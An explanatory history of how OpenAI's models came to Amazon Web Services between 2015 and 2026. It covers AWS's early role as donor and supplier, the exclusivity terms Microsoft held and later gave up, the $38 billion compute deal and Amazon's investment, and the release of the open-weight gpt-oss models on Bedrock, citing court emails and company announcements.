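# How OpenAI's models came to Amazon Web Services, 2015 to 2026

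## OpenAI, AWS and the three kinds of tie between them

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing, storage and software services to other organisations. On 28 April 2026, AWS announced that its customers could use OpenAI's most capable models through AWS for the first time, along with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (*Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)*, 2026). This was a limited preview, open only to selected customers. A wider release followed in June, and in September OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, went on general sale on AWS, according to Amazon (2026).

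The two companies' dealings went back to December 2015, when AWS was a donor to OpenAI at its founding. Within a year OpenAI had made Microsoft's cloud its main one, and Microsoft later obtained exclusivity, a contractual right to be the only cloud provider offering specified OpenAI products. Microsoft gave up that right on 27 April 2026, one day before the AWS launch.

At the launch event, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that customers had asked for this "for a really long time", according to Runtime's *AWS and OpenAI come full circle*, an article in an enterprise technology newsletter. "This" meant the models behind ChatGPT, which AWS had not offered its customers before. By then, OpenAI had been renting AWS's machines for almost six months, AWS had been selling two other OpenAI models for almost nine months, and Amazon had agreed in February to buy a share of OpenAI.

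### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider runs data centres and sells the use of the machines and software in them. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *cloud computing* broadly as on-demand access over a network to a shared pool of resources, which a customer can take up and release with little effort. The pool includes servers, storage and finished applications. AWS can therefore sell bare machines to one customer and the output of a ready-made AI model to another. Its main rival is Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

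Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service that lets customers use AI models inside their AWS accounts without setting up or maintaining any machines. AWS's *Overview* says it offers a hundred or more models from developers including Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

Companies usually reach these models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to a model and receive answers. For example, an insurer's claims software might use one to summarise accident reports. The software sends Bedrock the name of a model, the text of a report, an instruction to summarise it, and a key that identifies the insurer's account. AWS runs the model, sends back the summary and adds a small charge to the insurer's bill.

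Very little of the insurer's program depends on whether the seller is OpenAI or AWS. In the examples in AWS's *Responses API*, a programmer can keep using OpenAI's software library with Amazon's address, an Amazon key and Amazon's name for the model. The services themselves differ more. According to OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS operates the Bedrock version and requests to it never pass through OpenAI's API, so some features may be missing or behave differently.

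The insurer could already buy OpenAI's models directly from OpenAI or through Azure. The benefits of buying through AWS are largely administrative. AWS announced that the permissions, private network connections and activity logs the insurer already uses in AWS also apply to the OpenAI models, and that the spending can count toward a cloud commitment, a customer's promise to spend a set sum with a cloud provider over a set period. An insurer that has promised AWS $10 million over three years could pay for OpenAI's models out of that sum.

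### Renting, selling and owning

OpenAI has three kinds of tie to Amazon, though news reports often treat them as one. The easiest way to tell them apart is to look at who pays whom in each.

OpenAI rents computers from AWS, and in November 2025 it announced a $38 billion contract to do so (OpenAI, 2025). AWS also sells access to OpenAI's models to third parties, such as the insurer. Finally, Amazon owns shares in OpenAI. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, with $15 billion first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

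These ties are easy to confuse. Under the February agreement, Amazon was to pay $50 billion for shares in OpenAI, and OpenAI was to pay Amazon more than $100 billion over eight years for computing. GeekWire, a technology news site, described the agreement as a "$50 billion investment and cloud deal" before explaining the computing contract separately.

AWS rents machines to OpenAI, but this gives it no more right to sell the models OpenAI runs on them than a landlord has to sell a shop's stock. In December 2025, a question that an employee of the insurer typed into ChatGPT might have been answered by a chip in an Amazon data centre, because OpenAI had hired machines from AWS for, among other things, "serving inference for ChatGPT" (running the model to answer users). A programmer at the same insurer who opened Bedrock would not have found that model there. Bedrock listed two OpenAI models,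 gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and neither was the one behind ChatGPT. AWS could not offer that model because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) had published that October, Azure kept its exclusivity over the API.

Owning a stake in OpenAI also does not give a company the right to sell its models. On the day that Amazon and OpenAI announced the investment, Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement that Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider of "stateless" OpenAI APIs, and that this covered anything arising from the collaboration with Amazon. Amazon was about to become a large shareholder but still could not host the ordinary API. Microsoft's rights were separate from its stake too. It held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI in October 2025, but its rights to use the models and to be their only cloud outlet came from other terms of the agreement.

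The ties overlap in places. In February 2026 OpenAI committed to using about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, partly to meet demand for products that AWS was going to sell. A product bought through AWS may therefore run on machines that OpenAI rents from AWS.

### Which models, and who keeps the conversation

The programmer in the example found some OpenAI models on Bedrock but not others because OpenAI releases its models in two ways. A trained model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called its weights. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its most capable models, called frontier models, so an outside company can host them only with OpenAI's agreement. In April 2026 the frontier models included GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI (2026) called GPT-5.5 its best.

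gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are open-weight models: OpenAI has published the weights, and anyone may download and run them. Customers can also modify them for their own purposes, as AWS (2025) pointed out when it added the pair to its services. AWS was far from alone in offering them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI's open weight models gain AWS distribution* lists fourteen services and tools through which people could get or run the two models, Azure among them. So "OpenAI is on AWS" was already true in August 2025, in a sense that would not have helped a customer who wanted the model behind ChatGPT.

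Use of an API can also be stateless or stateful, depending on whether the provider stores anything between requests. OpenAI's developer documentation includes the requests "Tell me a joke" and "Explain why this is funny." If a program sends only the second request to a stateless API, the model has no joke to explain, so the program has to send the first request and the joke again, followed by the new question. With a stateful API, the provider stores the first exchange under an identifier, and the program sends only the new question and that identifier. On Bedrock, AWS stores such exchanges for 30 days unless the customer turns storage off.

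The two cases differ in who keeps the transcript, but the model can be the same. Either way, the model has to process the earlier text again, and OpenAI charges for that text even when the program sent only an identifier.

The distinction between stateless and stateful systems also marked the limit of Microsoft's exclusivity in February 2026. Only Azure could host the stateless API, but OpenAI and AWS announced that they were building a Stateful Runtime Environment for Bedrock. The system was for agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps and uses other software along the way. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes how an agent would carry its history, the state of its tools and unfinished work, and the limits of its permissions from one step to the next. AWS launched the system in preview in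 April under the name Bedrock Managed Agents.

### The main events, December 2015 to April 2026

Most of the dates below come from the companies' own announcements. The early dates come from OpenAI (2015), on its founding; Brockman, Sutskever and Altman (2016), in *OpenAI and Microsoft*; OpenAI (2019), on Microsoft's first investment; and a January 2023 OpenAI post. Microsoft (2025) announced a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft supply new computing capacity before OpenAI could buy it elsewhere, and OpenAI (2026) described the amendment that ended exclusivity. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models* (2025) gives the date the open-weight models reached Bedrock.

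Several of these events changed Microsoft's rights but nothing at AWS. For those events, the last column shows the tie with AWS that the change blocked or allowed.

| Date | Event | Tie with AWS |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2015 | OpenAI names AWS among its founding donors | None of the three (a gift) |
| 15 November 2016 | Brockman and colleagues announce Azure as OpenAI's primary cloud | Renting |
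| 22 July 2019 | OpenAI takes $1 billion from Microsoft, its new exclusive cloud provider | Renting (closed) |
| 23 January 2023 | OpenAI confirms Azure as exclusive cloud for its research, API and products | Renting and selling (closed) |
| 21 January 2025 | Microsoft accepts a right of first refusal in place of exclusivity on new capacity | Renting (partly opened) |
| 5 August 2025 | AWS puts two OpenAI models on Bedrock | Selling (open-weight models only) |
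| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI announces the end of the right of first refusal; the API stays on Azure | Renting (opened); selling (opened for non-API products) |
| 3 November 2025 | OpenAI announces its $38 billion computing contract with AWS | Renting |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI and Amazon announce more computing, a joint product for Bedrock and a $50 billion investment | All three |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI gains the right to serve all its products on any cloud | Selling (opened) |
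| 28 April 2026 | AWS begins a limited preview of OpenAI's frontier models on Bedrock | Selling |

The 2015 gift is hard to classify as one of the three kinds of tie, because OpenAI was then a non-profit with no shares to offer in return and did not say in its announcement whether AWS was giving money or computing time. The later rows are clearer. Microsoft began to relax its exclusive right to rent computing to OpenAI in January 2025, and gave up its exclusive right to offer the API fifteen months later.

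### Who produced the records

The sources for this history were written for very different readers. Much of the evidence for 2015 to 2018 is private correspondence that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. (The trial was opening in Oakland on the day of the AWS launch, so Altman appeared at the launch only on video.) People tend to write more frankly in private than in announcements, but the parties to a lawsuit choose which correspondence to put before the court.

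Sources for the years after 2019 include the terms that Microsoft and OpenAI published on their blogs. These are good evidence of what the companies were willing to say publicly about their agreement, but they are summaries, and a contract's exact wording can matter a great deal. As a listed company, Amazon must also file documents with the US securities regulator, and it faces legal penalties if they mislead investors.

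Press reports add details that no company has announced, sometimes from unnamed sources. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*, for example, relies on a single unnamed source for the news that Google was studying how it might work with OpenAI. Readers cannot judge what such a source knows or wants. An internal memo by Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, which surfaced in April 2026, is easier to weigh because readers know who wrote it and that her job is to sell OpenAI's products.

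AWS's and OpenAI's product pages are the best guide to what a customer could buy, provided the reader knows the date of the version, because the companies rewrite the pages as products change. One version of AWS's Bedrock overview presented GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as new, while a later version presents GPT-6 Astra as new.

Garman made this remark on stage as the head of AWS, which was selling the product. It is good evidence of how AWS wanted to present the launch, but weaker evidence of what its customers had been asking for.

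## Court records: AWS as OpenAI's first cloud, 2015 to 2018

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and co-chaired it with Altman. In his 2024 lawsuit he accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning its non-profit mission, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Some of the emails and slides that came out in the case concern whose computers OpenAI should use, which had little to do with Musk's complaint.

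The documents became public in stages. In November 2024, Musk's lawyers attached a 2016 email thread about a Microsoft cloud deal to an amended complaint, and they filed many more exhibits before the trial. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents and described that later batch as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. Once the trial began, Musk's side no longer had sole control over which exhibits became public, because *Pretrial Order No 1 in Musk v. Altman* (2026) required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit each day. OpenAI had also selected emails and posted them on its blog in 2024. An online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combines these with emails from the case.

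Musk needed documents that made OpenAI look like a charity that had turned into a business, and it is hard to see what he would have gained from a misleading figure for a cloud discount. A bigger problem is that Amazon was not a party to the case, and everything in these exhibits about its terms comes from either a competitor that wanted the business or a customer that was leaving.

### Donor and supplier

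In its founding announcement of December 2015, OpenAI listed AWS as a donor, along with the Indian IT company Infosys, the non-profit lab YC Research, and six individuals. The donors had committed a total of $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, according to the copy of the announcement in the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI Announced* (2015). The announcement did not break the total down by donor.

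Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, noticed AWS's name within hours. "Did we get called to participate?" he asked his team on 12 December, adding that AWS "seems to have sneaked in there". GeekWire reports that he also wondered how the lab could be truly open if it used only Amazon's cloud. Microsoft was soon talking to OpenAI, and the two companies had a non-disclosure agreement dated 17 March 2016.

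The main evidence for what AWS supplied is a Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 called "OpenAI on Azure Big Compute". According to GeekWire's account of the slides, OpenAI was running its research on AWS under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, and the contract was up for renewal that September. Microsoft was describing a rival's contract, and its staff may well have learned the terms from OpenAI, which was negotiating with Microsoft at the time and had a strong incentive to make its existing deal sound generous.

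*Infrastructure for deep learning*, a post OpenAI wrote for other engineers the same year, provides a partial check. OpenAI said it owned some servers, fitted mostly with Titan X GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations at once and that researchers use to train most AI models. It used AWS for ordinary processors and for jobs that needed more GPUs than it owned. One experiment began on a single Titan X, moved to 60 of them and then, within weeks, needed nearly 1,600 GPUs at AWS. Jobs like this sometimes used up the capacity of a whole AWS region, one of the geographic areas into which AWS divides its data centres. OpenAI's machines were spread over three regions, and it wrote software that sent the overflow from one region to another.

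AWS was clearly a substantial supplier, but OpenAI's account of the terms differed from Microsoft's. OpenAI wrote that AWS had "generously agreed to donate a large amount of compute" and did not mention paying for any.

Both descriptions could refer to the same arrangement. That August, Altman called an offer from Microsoft a "$50 million compute donation", and the written terms that followed were $60 million of computing for $10 million, so he was evidently counting the discount as a donation. Counted the same way, the AWS deal was a $40 million donation, which may be why AWS was on the donor list. This is a guess, though. AWS could also have given OpenAI some computing free and sold it the rest at a discount.

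### Altman's reasons for leaving

Altman told Musk about the Microsoft offer in late August 2016, shortly before the AWS contract came up for renewal. He asked whether Musk had any reason not to like Microsoft, "or care about us switching over from Amazon". Musk said he slightly preferred Microsoft because he thought better of Nadella than of Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, although he hated Microsoft's marketing department. He then asked what had happened with Amazon.

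Altman gave two reasons. Amazon had started "really dicking us around" on the terms and conditions, "especially on marketing commits", meaning promises to help promote the supplier. Amazon's offering also "wasn't that good technically anyway". He did not mention price in the part of the email that GeekWire quotes.

Altman wanted Musk's approval for a deal he had already negotiated, so he had little reason to present Amazon's side. The technical complaint is the easier of the two to check. OpenAI's engineers had written publicly about running out of room in AWS regions, and joked that "even AWS does not have infinite capacity". They made the remark in passing, in a post that was otherwise friendly to AWS.

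OpenAI gave a more specific technical reason in November, when it announced the move. Brockman and colleagues wrote that Azure offered K80s, a type of Nvidia GPU, connected by InfiniBand, a very fast network. Network speed matters when researchers train one model across many machines, because the GPUs must keep exchanging results and have to wait if the connection is slow. OpenAI's engineers had noted earlier in the year that doubling the number of GPUs usually fell well short of doubling a job's speed.

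Some evidence outside the emails supports the technical reason. The only evidence for the dispute over marketing is Altman's account, and Microsoft turned out to want much the same thing.

### Microsoft's offer and the promotion clause

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces a non-binding term sheet from Microsoft that Altman sent Musk on 16 September. Microsoft would supply Azure computing worth $60 million at list prices over three years. OpenAI would pay $10 million, and if it used less than that, it would still owe the balance.

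Microsoft also wanted publicity, so it proposed a joint press release and an appearance by Altman and Nadella at Ignite, a Microsoft conference. OpenAI would try out three Microsoft products, including CNTK, a toolkit for building neural networks, and send back suggestions. It would then "evangelize" the products to other researchers and developers, and promote Azure as its preferred public cloud. OpenAI would decide whether to actually use the products.

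Musk replied half an hour later that the terms "actually made me feel nauseous". He suggested that Microsoft donate spare computing time without a contract, in an arrangement that either side could end at any time. Altman answered that he had reacted the same way to the clause and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. He added that OpenAI was no longer asking only for spare capacity because his team wanted more certainty that the machines would be available.

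Four days later Sam Teller, Musk's chief of staff, relayed a revised offer. OpenAI would make a "good faith effort" at its sole discretion, either side could end the agreement at any time, and there would be no evangelizing. Musk accepted, provided Microsoft did not use the deal in "active messaging".

Teller described this version as being "for a full $50m", by which he more probably meant the value of the discount, as Altman had in August, than the price OpenAI would pay. GeekWire's 2024 report on the thread took it to mean the price. That would have been five times the price of four days earlier, when OpenAI's co-chair was holding out for a free donation. It also conflicts with a 2017 email in which Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, recalled the 2016 deal as $10 million for $60 million of Azure services.

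Microsoft therefore gave way on the very point that Altman had complained about at Amazon. Whether Amazon would have done the same is unknown.

### What the discounts were worth

OpenAI paid $10 million for AWS computing with a list price of $50 million, or 20 cents on the dollar. It was to pay the same amount for Azure computing with a list price of $60 million, or about 17 cents on the dollar. If the two companies' list prices were similar, Azure offered a fifth more computing for the same money.

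According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, Microsoft emails from 2017 put Azure's list price at $1.15 per GPU hour (one GPU used for one hour) and OpenAI's price at $0.24. That is about 21 cents on the dollar, which is closer to the AWS rate than to the 17 cents in Microsoft's own term sheet. Microsoft may have discounted GPUs less steeply than the other computing in the deal, or the list price may have changed in between. At $0.24 an hour, $10 million would keep roughly 1,600 GPUs running continuously for three years.

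List prices also make the gifts look larger than they were. Tanzer wrote that Microsoft had projected a $15 million loss on the 2016 deal. If that loss was Microsoft's costs minus OpenAI's $10 million payment, Microsoft expected to spend about $25 million on computing that it listed at $60 million. The discount that Altman called a $50 million donation would then have cost Microsoft $15 million. No comparable figure for AWS has emerged from the case.

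Microsoft's offer may not have been the more generous one. Its $60 million covered three years. GeekWire does not give the length of the AWS deal, but a renewal date nine months after OpenAI's founding suggests it was short. If the $50 million of AWS computing was for a single year, it was worth far more per month than Microsoft's offer. That would fit Altman's explanation, in which price played no part.

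### The move to Azure

In its November announcement, OpenAI called Azure its "primary" cloud, for "most" of its large-scale experiments, so this was not a complete break with AWS. The migration from AWS followed in early 2017, according to *OpenAI* (2018), a case study by CNCF, the foundation behind the Kubernetes software that OpenAI used to distribute jobs among its machines. By mid-2018 OpenAI was running its experiments on Azure and in its own data centres.

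AWS seems to have remained one of OpenAI's backers for a while. An undated copy of OpenAI's "About" page links to both Microsoft and AWS, apparently as sponsors. The page probably dates from around 2017, because it gives the staff as 60 people and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, counted 55 that July.

Musk's condition about active messaging did not hold for long. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft published a post titled *Choose Azure, like OpenAI did, to power your compute intensive workloads*. Microsoft also attributed OpenAI's choice partly to Azure Batch and the Microsoft Cognitive Toolkit, the new name for CNTK, in the description of an online video, *Why OpenAI chose Azure*. Both were on the list of products OpenAI had refused to evangelize two months earlier. Brockman and colleagues mentioned neither, and OpenAI's engineers had written that year that they mostly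 used TensorFlow, a competing toolkit from Google.

The 2016 contracts covered only OpenAI's rental of cloud computing from AWS. OpenAI was a non-profit that gave away most of its research, and it had no commercial models for AWS to resell. When OpenAI left, AWS's other customers did not lose any product they could have bought, so the demand Garman described at the 2026 launch cannot date from this period.

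### Microsoft's fear of losing OpenAI to Amazon

OpenAI was using its Azure credits so quickly that Tanzer expected three years' worth to run out in half that time. Much of the demand came from training software to win at Dota 2, a video game played by two teams of five. In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed ten times as many GPUs within a month or two. Musk then called Nadella to ask for 10,000 servers, and later told his colleagues that this would be a "major opportunity" for Microsoft to promote Azure over other clouds.

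On 11 August 2017 OpenAI's software won a one-against-one match, and Nadella emailed his congratulations. Altman then asked for help with the full five-a-side game. He estimated that it would take $300 million of computing at Azure's list prices and said OpenAI could fund "some of it but not that much".

Jason Zander, who ran Azure, liked the publicity Altman and Musk could bring but not the cost. He told Nadella that the deal would need to generate more than $500 million in extra revenue to make sense, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. After reviewing the figures, he wrote in an email that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract, which made it "a non-starter". (GeekWire had reported this email before the trial, but with the numbers blacked out.) Altman then proposed a partnership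 with Xbox, Microsoft's games business. The Xbox team was interested, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million of extra credits OpenAI wanted.

Amazon came up in January 2018, when Microsoft's executives were debating whether to keep subsidising OpenAI. Tanzer reported that OpenAI's people "have been up in the area recently across the lake", which GeekWire says refers to Amazon's Seattle headquarters. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, could not see what Microsoft was getting for its money. He wrote that OpenAI was treating the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". But he worried about the publicity if Microsoft stopped paying and OpenAI were to "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and criticise Azure.

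Zander worried about a more serious worst case, in which OpenAI would leave for AWS and then "land with some big new innovation that is shared with our competition". A version of Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* credited this line to Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, but PC Gamer, which quotes the thread at greater length, attributes it to Zander. He argued that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced that OpenAI would produce nothing of unique value to whichever cloud company worked with it.

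Scott was worried about bad publicity from one departing customer, which would have passed, whereas Zander was thinking about who would get to use OpenAI's inventions. Nadella was dissatisfied for a similar reason. He wrote that Microsoft was "just renting/discounting" hardware to OpenAI and that nothing OpenAI learned was feeding back into Microsoft's own work.

Other executives doubted there was much to lose. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, thought the arrangement made no financial sense and had seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough when he visited OpenAI. Scott was not sure that OpenAI's goodwill alone was worth the price.

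GeekWire reports that Microsoft passed on the Dota 2 project and that OpenAI contracted with Google for it. Microsoft did fear Amazon, but not enough to pay for the project. The CNCF case study slightly supports the report of a Google contract. In it, OpenAI's head of infrastructure said in 2018 that the company's games team had been trying out Google's cloud, though he was talking about research on old console games.

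It is also unclear how close OpenAI came to returning to AWS. The quoted emails include no offer from Amazon, only Tanzer's remark about a visit across the lake. OpenAI was asking Microsoft for money at the time, so it stood to gain if Microsoft believed Amazon was interested. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, which removed the risk of a return to AWS.

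## Published terms: what Microsoft's exclusivity barred and what it let through, 2019 to 2025

Between July 2019 and October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft publicly described the terms of their partnership four times. The terms mattered to AWS because they determined whether OpenAI could rent computers from companies other than Microsoft, and whether those companies could sell OpenAI's models. The contracts are mostly unpublished, and the companies' short summaries sometimes leave out details that AWS's position depended on.

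### An exclusive cloud and a "preferred" seller, 2019

OpenAI and Microsoft announced their deal on 22 July 2019. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider". Microsoft (2019) used "exclusive computing partnership" in its headline and said OpenAI would move its services to Azure. OpenAI could therefore no longer rent computing from AWS or from Google, whose cloud OpenAI's games team had been trying out a year earlier.

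Both companies used a weaker term for Microsoft's role in commercialising OpenAI's technology, calling it the "preferred partner". Greg Brockman, the co-founder who wrote OpenAI's post, explained that the research needed a lot of capital but that building a product would mean changing OpenAI's focus. OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead. Brockman described AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person.

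A preferred partner usually gets the first chance to buy or the best terms, but others can still buy afterwards. Neither announcement rules out a licence for Amazon, although the contract may have. This made little difference at the time because OpenAI was not yet selling any models.

### All workloads on Azure, 2023

By January 2023 OpenAI had an API, and Microsoft was selling access to the same models through its Azure OpenAI Service. That month OpenAI announced another multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft and wrote that Azure would "remain the exclusive cloud provider for all OpenAI workloads", listing research, the API and products. A workload is any job that computers do, so OpenAI still could not rent computers from AWS to train a model, answer a programmer's request or run ChatGPT.

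Microsoft (2023) said the agreement let each company "independently commercialize" the technology, a line OpenAI left out of its own post. OpenAI could sell to its own customers, including companies that kept everything else on AWS, but the models had to run on Azure. The insurer could have bought access from OpenAI, and its claims software in an Amazon data centre could have sent each report over the internet to a model in a Microsoft data centre. But AWS could not run the model or add the charge to the insurer's AWS bill.

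The public wording leaves unclear whether a copy of a model that AWS licensed and ran for its own customers would have been an "OpenAI workload". Outside observers assumed there was no such loophole. *AWS Offers OpenAI's Models on Its Platform for the First Time*, a report from the payments and technology news site PYMNTS, described all of OpenAI's proprietary models as "contractually exclusive to Microsoft". Constellation Research noted in August 2025 that customers had so far been able to get OpenAI's models only from OpenAI or through Microsoft.

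Counting from the first announcement in 2019 to the change of January 2025, Microsoft's exclusivity lasted five and a half years. Brockman used the word "exclusive" in 2019, and OpenAI wrote in 2023 that Azure would "remain" exclusive. Reporters often date the exclusivity from 2023 instead. *OpenAI's open language model is imminent*, Tom Warren's July 2025 report for The Verge, does so, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI inks $38B AI infrastructure deal with AWS* (2025) puts Microsoft's time as sole cloud provider at about two years.

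The later date may be more useful for AWS's customers, since they could hardly miss a product before anyone was selling it. By January 2023, Azure customers could build on GPT, the image generator DALL·E and an early code-writing model also called Codex. When AWS launched OpenAI's frontier models in April 2026, its customers had been able to see OpenAI's models on a rival's cloud for at least three years and three months.

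### The right of first refusal, January to October 2025

Microsoft first let OpenAI seek computing capacity from other providers on 21 January 2025, the day OpenAI announced Stargate, a venture to build data centres. Microsoft wrote that its exclusivity on new capacity was changing to a right of first refusal.

If OpenAI wanted another 100,000 GPUs under the 2023 terms, it had to get them from Azure or go without. Under the new terms, it had to give Microsoft the chance to supply them, and if Microsoft declined, OpenAI could take the order to Oracle, Google or AWS. Microsoft did not publish how long it had to decide, whether it had to match a rival's price, or what counted as "new" capacity. Those details determine how much the right is worth, because a cloud company may not prepare a serious bid if Microsoft can match it and take the order.

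Microsoft also said it had "approved" OpenAI building its own capacity, primarily for research and training. If OpenAI needed approval for that, the earlier exclusivity must have limited its own data centres as well as its dealings with other clouds. In the same post, Microsoft said OpenAI had made a large new commitment to buy from Azure.

The terms on selling OpenAI's models did not loosen. Microsoft said the OpenAI API was exclusive to Azure and would remain so for the rest of the contract, which ran through 2030. AWS could now hope to rent computing capacity to OpenAI, but it was no closer to offering GPT models on Bedrock.

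OpenAI soon used its new freedom, listing Google as a cloud partner in July 2025, according to Quartz, while Microsoft's right was still in force. Oracle's campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, started coming online the same year, and by November SiliconANGLE was describing Oracle as OpenAI's largest cloud provider, with a $300 billion contract. Microsoft must have turned down some of this business, waived its right, or had no right over it.

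The right of first refusal lasted forty weeks. Microsoft and OpenAI announced its end on 28 October 2025, in a sentence that also committed OpenAI to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Putting the two together suggests a trade, in which Microsoft gave up its claim on future orders for one very large order now. (These are the dates of the announcements. The companies did not say when either change took legal effect.)

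Six days later OpenAI announced its $38 billion contract with AWS. A contract of that size would normally take longer than six days to negotiate, so the two companies had presumably been talking while Microsoft could still have claimed the business.

### API products and everything else, October 2025

The October agreement also changed what other clouds could sell. Azure kept its exclusivity over the API, but until AGI rather than through 2030, as Microsoft had said in January. An independent panel of experts would check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The word "now" in the bullet point about the panel implies that OpenAI's own declaration had previously been enough, or at least that no such panel had existed.

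The companies did not name the panel or publish the test its members would apply. Brockman's 2019 description of AGI shows how much judgement the test might need, since experts could argue for years about whether a system had mastered a field. AWS therefore had no date to plan for, because the exclusivity might end well before 2030 or continue long after it.

OpenAI also gained permission to develop "some products" jointly with other companies. Joint API products had to stay on Azure, but OpenAI could serve other joint products on any cloud.

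The difference is clear in simple cases. The insurer's claims software uses an API, whereas an employee who types a question into ChatGPT uses a finished application, which OpenAI could now run on AWS. Bedrock's purpose was to sell API access, so the agreement kept AWS out of the business it most wanted to enter.

Other cases are harder to classify, and the companies did not define "API product" in their post. A coding agent is an application that a programmer uses directly, but it works by sending a stream of requests to a model. An agent that runs for days on a cloud provider's machines, and that a customer's software starts and stops, has some features of an application and some of an API. Readers of the October announcement could not have said with confidence whether either one counted as an API product.

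The contract may have been more precise than the October post summarizing it. In February 2026, when OpenAI and Amazon announced their joint product, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that such collaborations "were always contemplated under our agreements" and that the terms had not changed since October. Yet their February statement confined Azure's exclusivity to "stateless" APIs, a word the October post did not use. If the terms had not changed, the agreement already contained this limit, which mattered greatly to AWS.

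Analysts reading the summary in 2025 saw no opening for AWS. Gartner's *The Next Chapter of Microsoft—OpenAI*, a research note from 13 November 2025, described Azure as keeping "exclusive access to OpenAI's frontier APIs". According to the note, business customers could get OpenAI's models directly from OpenAI or through Microsoft. AWS had won its computing contract ten days earlier.

The companies announced one customer-specific exception, which let OpenAI provide API access to US government national security customers "regardless of the cloud provider". A US intelligence agency with data on AWS could, in principle, use OpenAI's API there. The wording would not obviously cover a US tax office, and it would not cover a foreign defence ministry. The companies did not name any agency that had asked for the exception, or any cloud provider that would serve these customers.

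They also wrote that OpenAI was "now able" to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. This is odd, because OpenAI had released two of them twelve weeks earlier, and AWS was already selling access to both.

### How gpt-oss got round the exclusivity

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Microsoft is very unlikely to have opposed the release. *Introducing gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) named Azure among the launch partners and said that Microsoft was bringing a version of the smaller model to Windows the same day. In July, Warren had reported, citing unnamed sources, that the coming model would be available on Azure and other large clouds. Perhaps Microsoft agreed to this one release and the October agreement turned its consent into a general rule. Or the older contract may never have forbidden open-weight releases, and the companies only wanted to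 remove any doubt.

The "capability criteria" are also unpublished. They may well limit how capable a model can be if OpenAI releases its weights. If OpenAI released the weights of its best model, every cloud could offer it, and Microsoft's exclusivity over the API would be worth very little.

AWS could sell the two models because OpenAI released their weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, and let anyone download them free of charge from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* summarises the licence as allowing free use, modification and redistribution, including for commercial purposes. PYMNTS adds that users receive rights to any relevant patents and must give proper attribution.

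AWS could therefore copy the files onto its own machines, run the models there and charge customers for the answers. A request from the insurer would go to AWS and back without passing through OpenAI's API or any computer OpenAI was renting. So neither Azure's exclusivity over the API nor Microsoft's right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing applied.

AWS would also keep its access to the models if the companies later fell out, because OpenAI could not revoke access once it had released the weights. OpenAI acknowledged this in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a technical report on the models and their risks, where its concern was that people might retrain the models to cause harm.

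Microsoft and Google also added the open-weight models within days, as AWSInsider's *AWS Jumps on OpenAI's gpt-oss Open-Weight AI Model Bandwagon* (2025) reported. The launch did not weaken Microsoft's hold on the proprietary models, so PYMNTS went too far in saying that it was "breaking Microsoft's exclusive hold on cloud distribution".

Still, AWS and OpenAI cooperated more than the licence required. OpenAI worked with AWS before the launch, and its product lead, Dmitry Pimenov, supplied a quotation for Amazon's announcement. PYMNTS noted that AWS had put the two companies' logos side by side, which companies usually do only when announcing an alliance together. Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, called the arrangement "far from a comprehensive deal" but thought it showed that the companies were interested in working together, and they announced a contract three months later.

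Before Amazon added OpenAI's models to Bedrock's catalogue, AWS customers could already run some older ones on machines they rented from AWS. OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and had openly released Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text. Amazon's statement that OpenAI's models were available to AWS customers "for the first time" is therefore fair only for models in Bedrock's catalogue.

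### What AWS customers could do with the models

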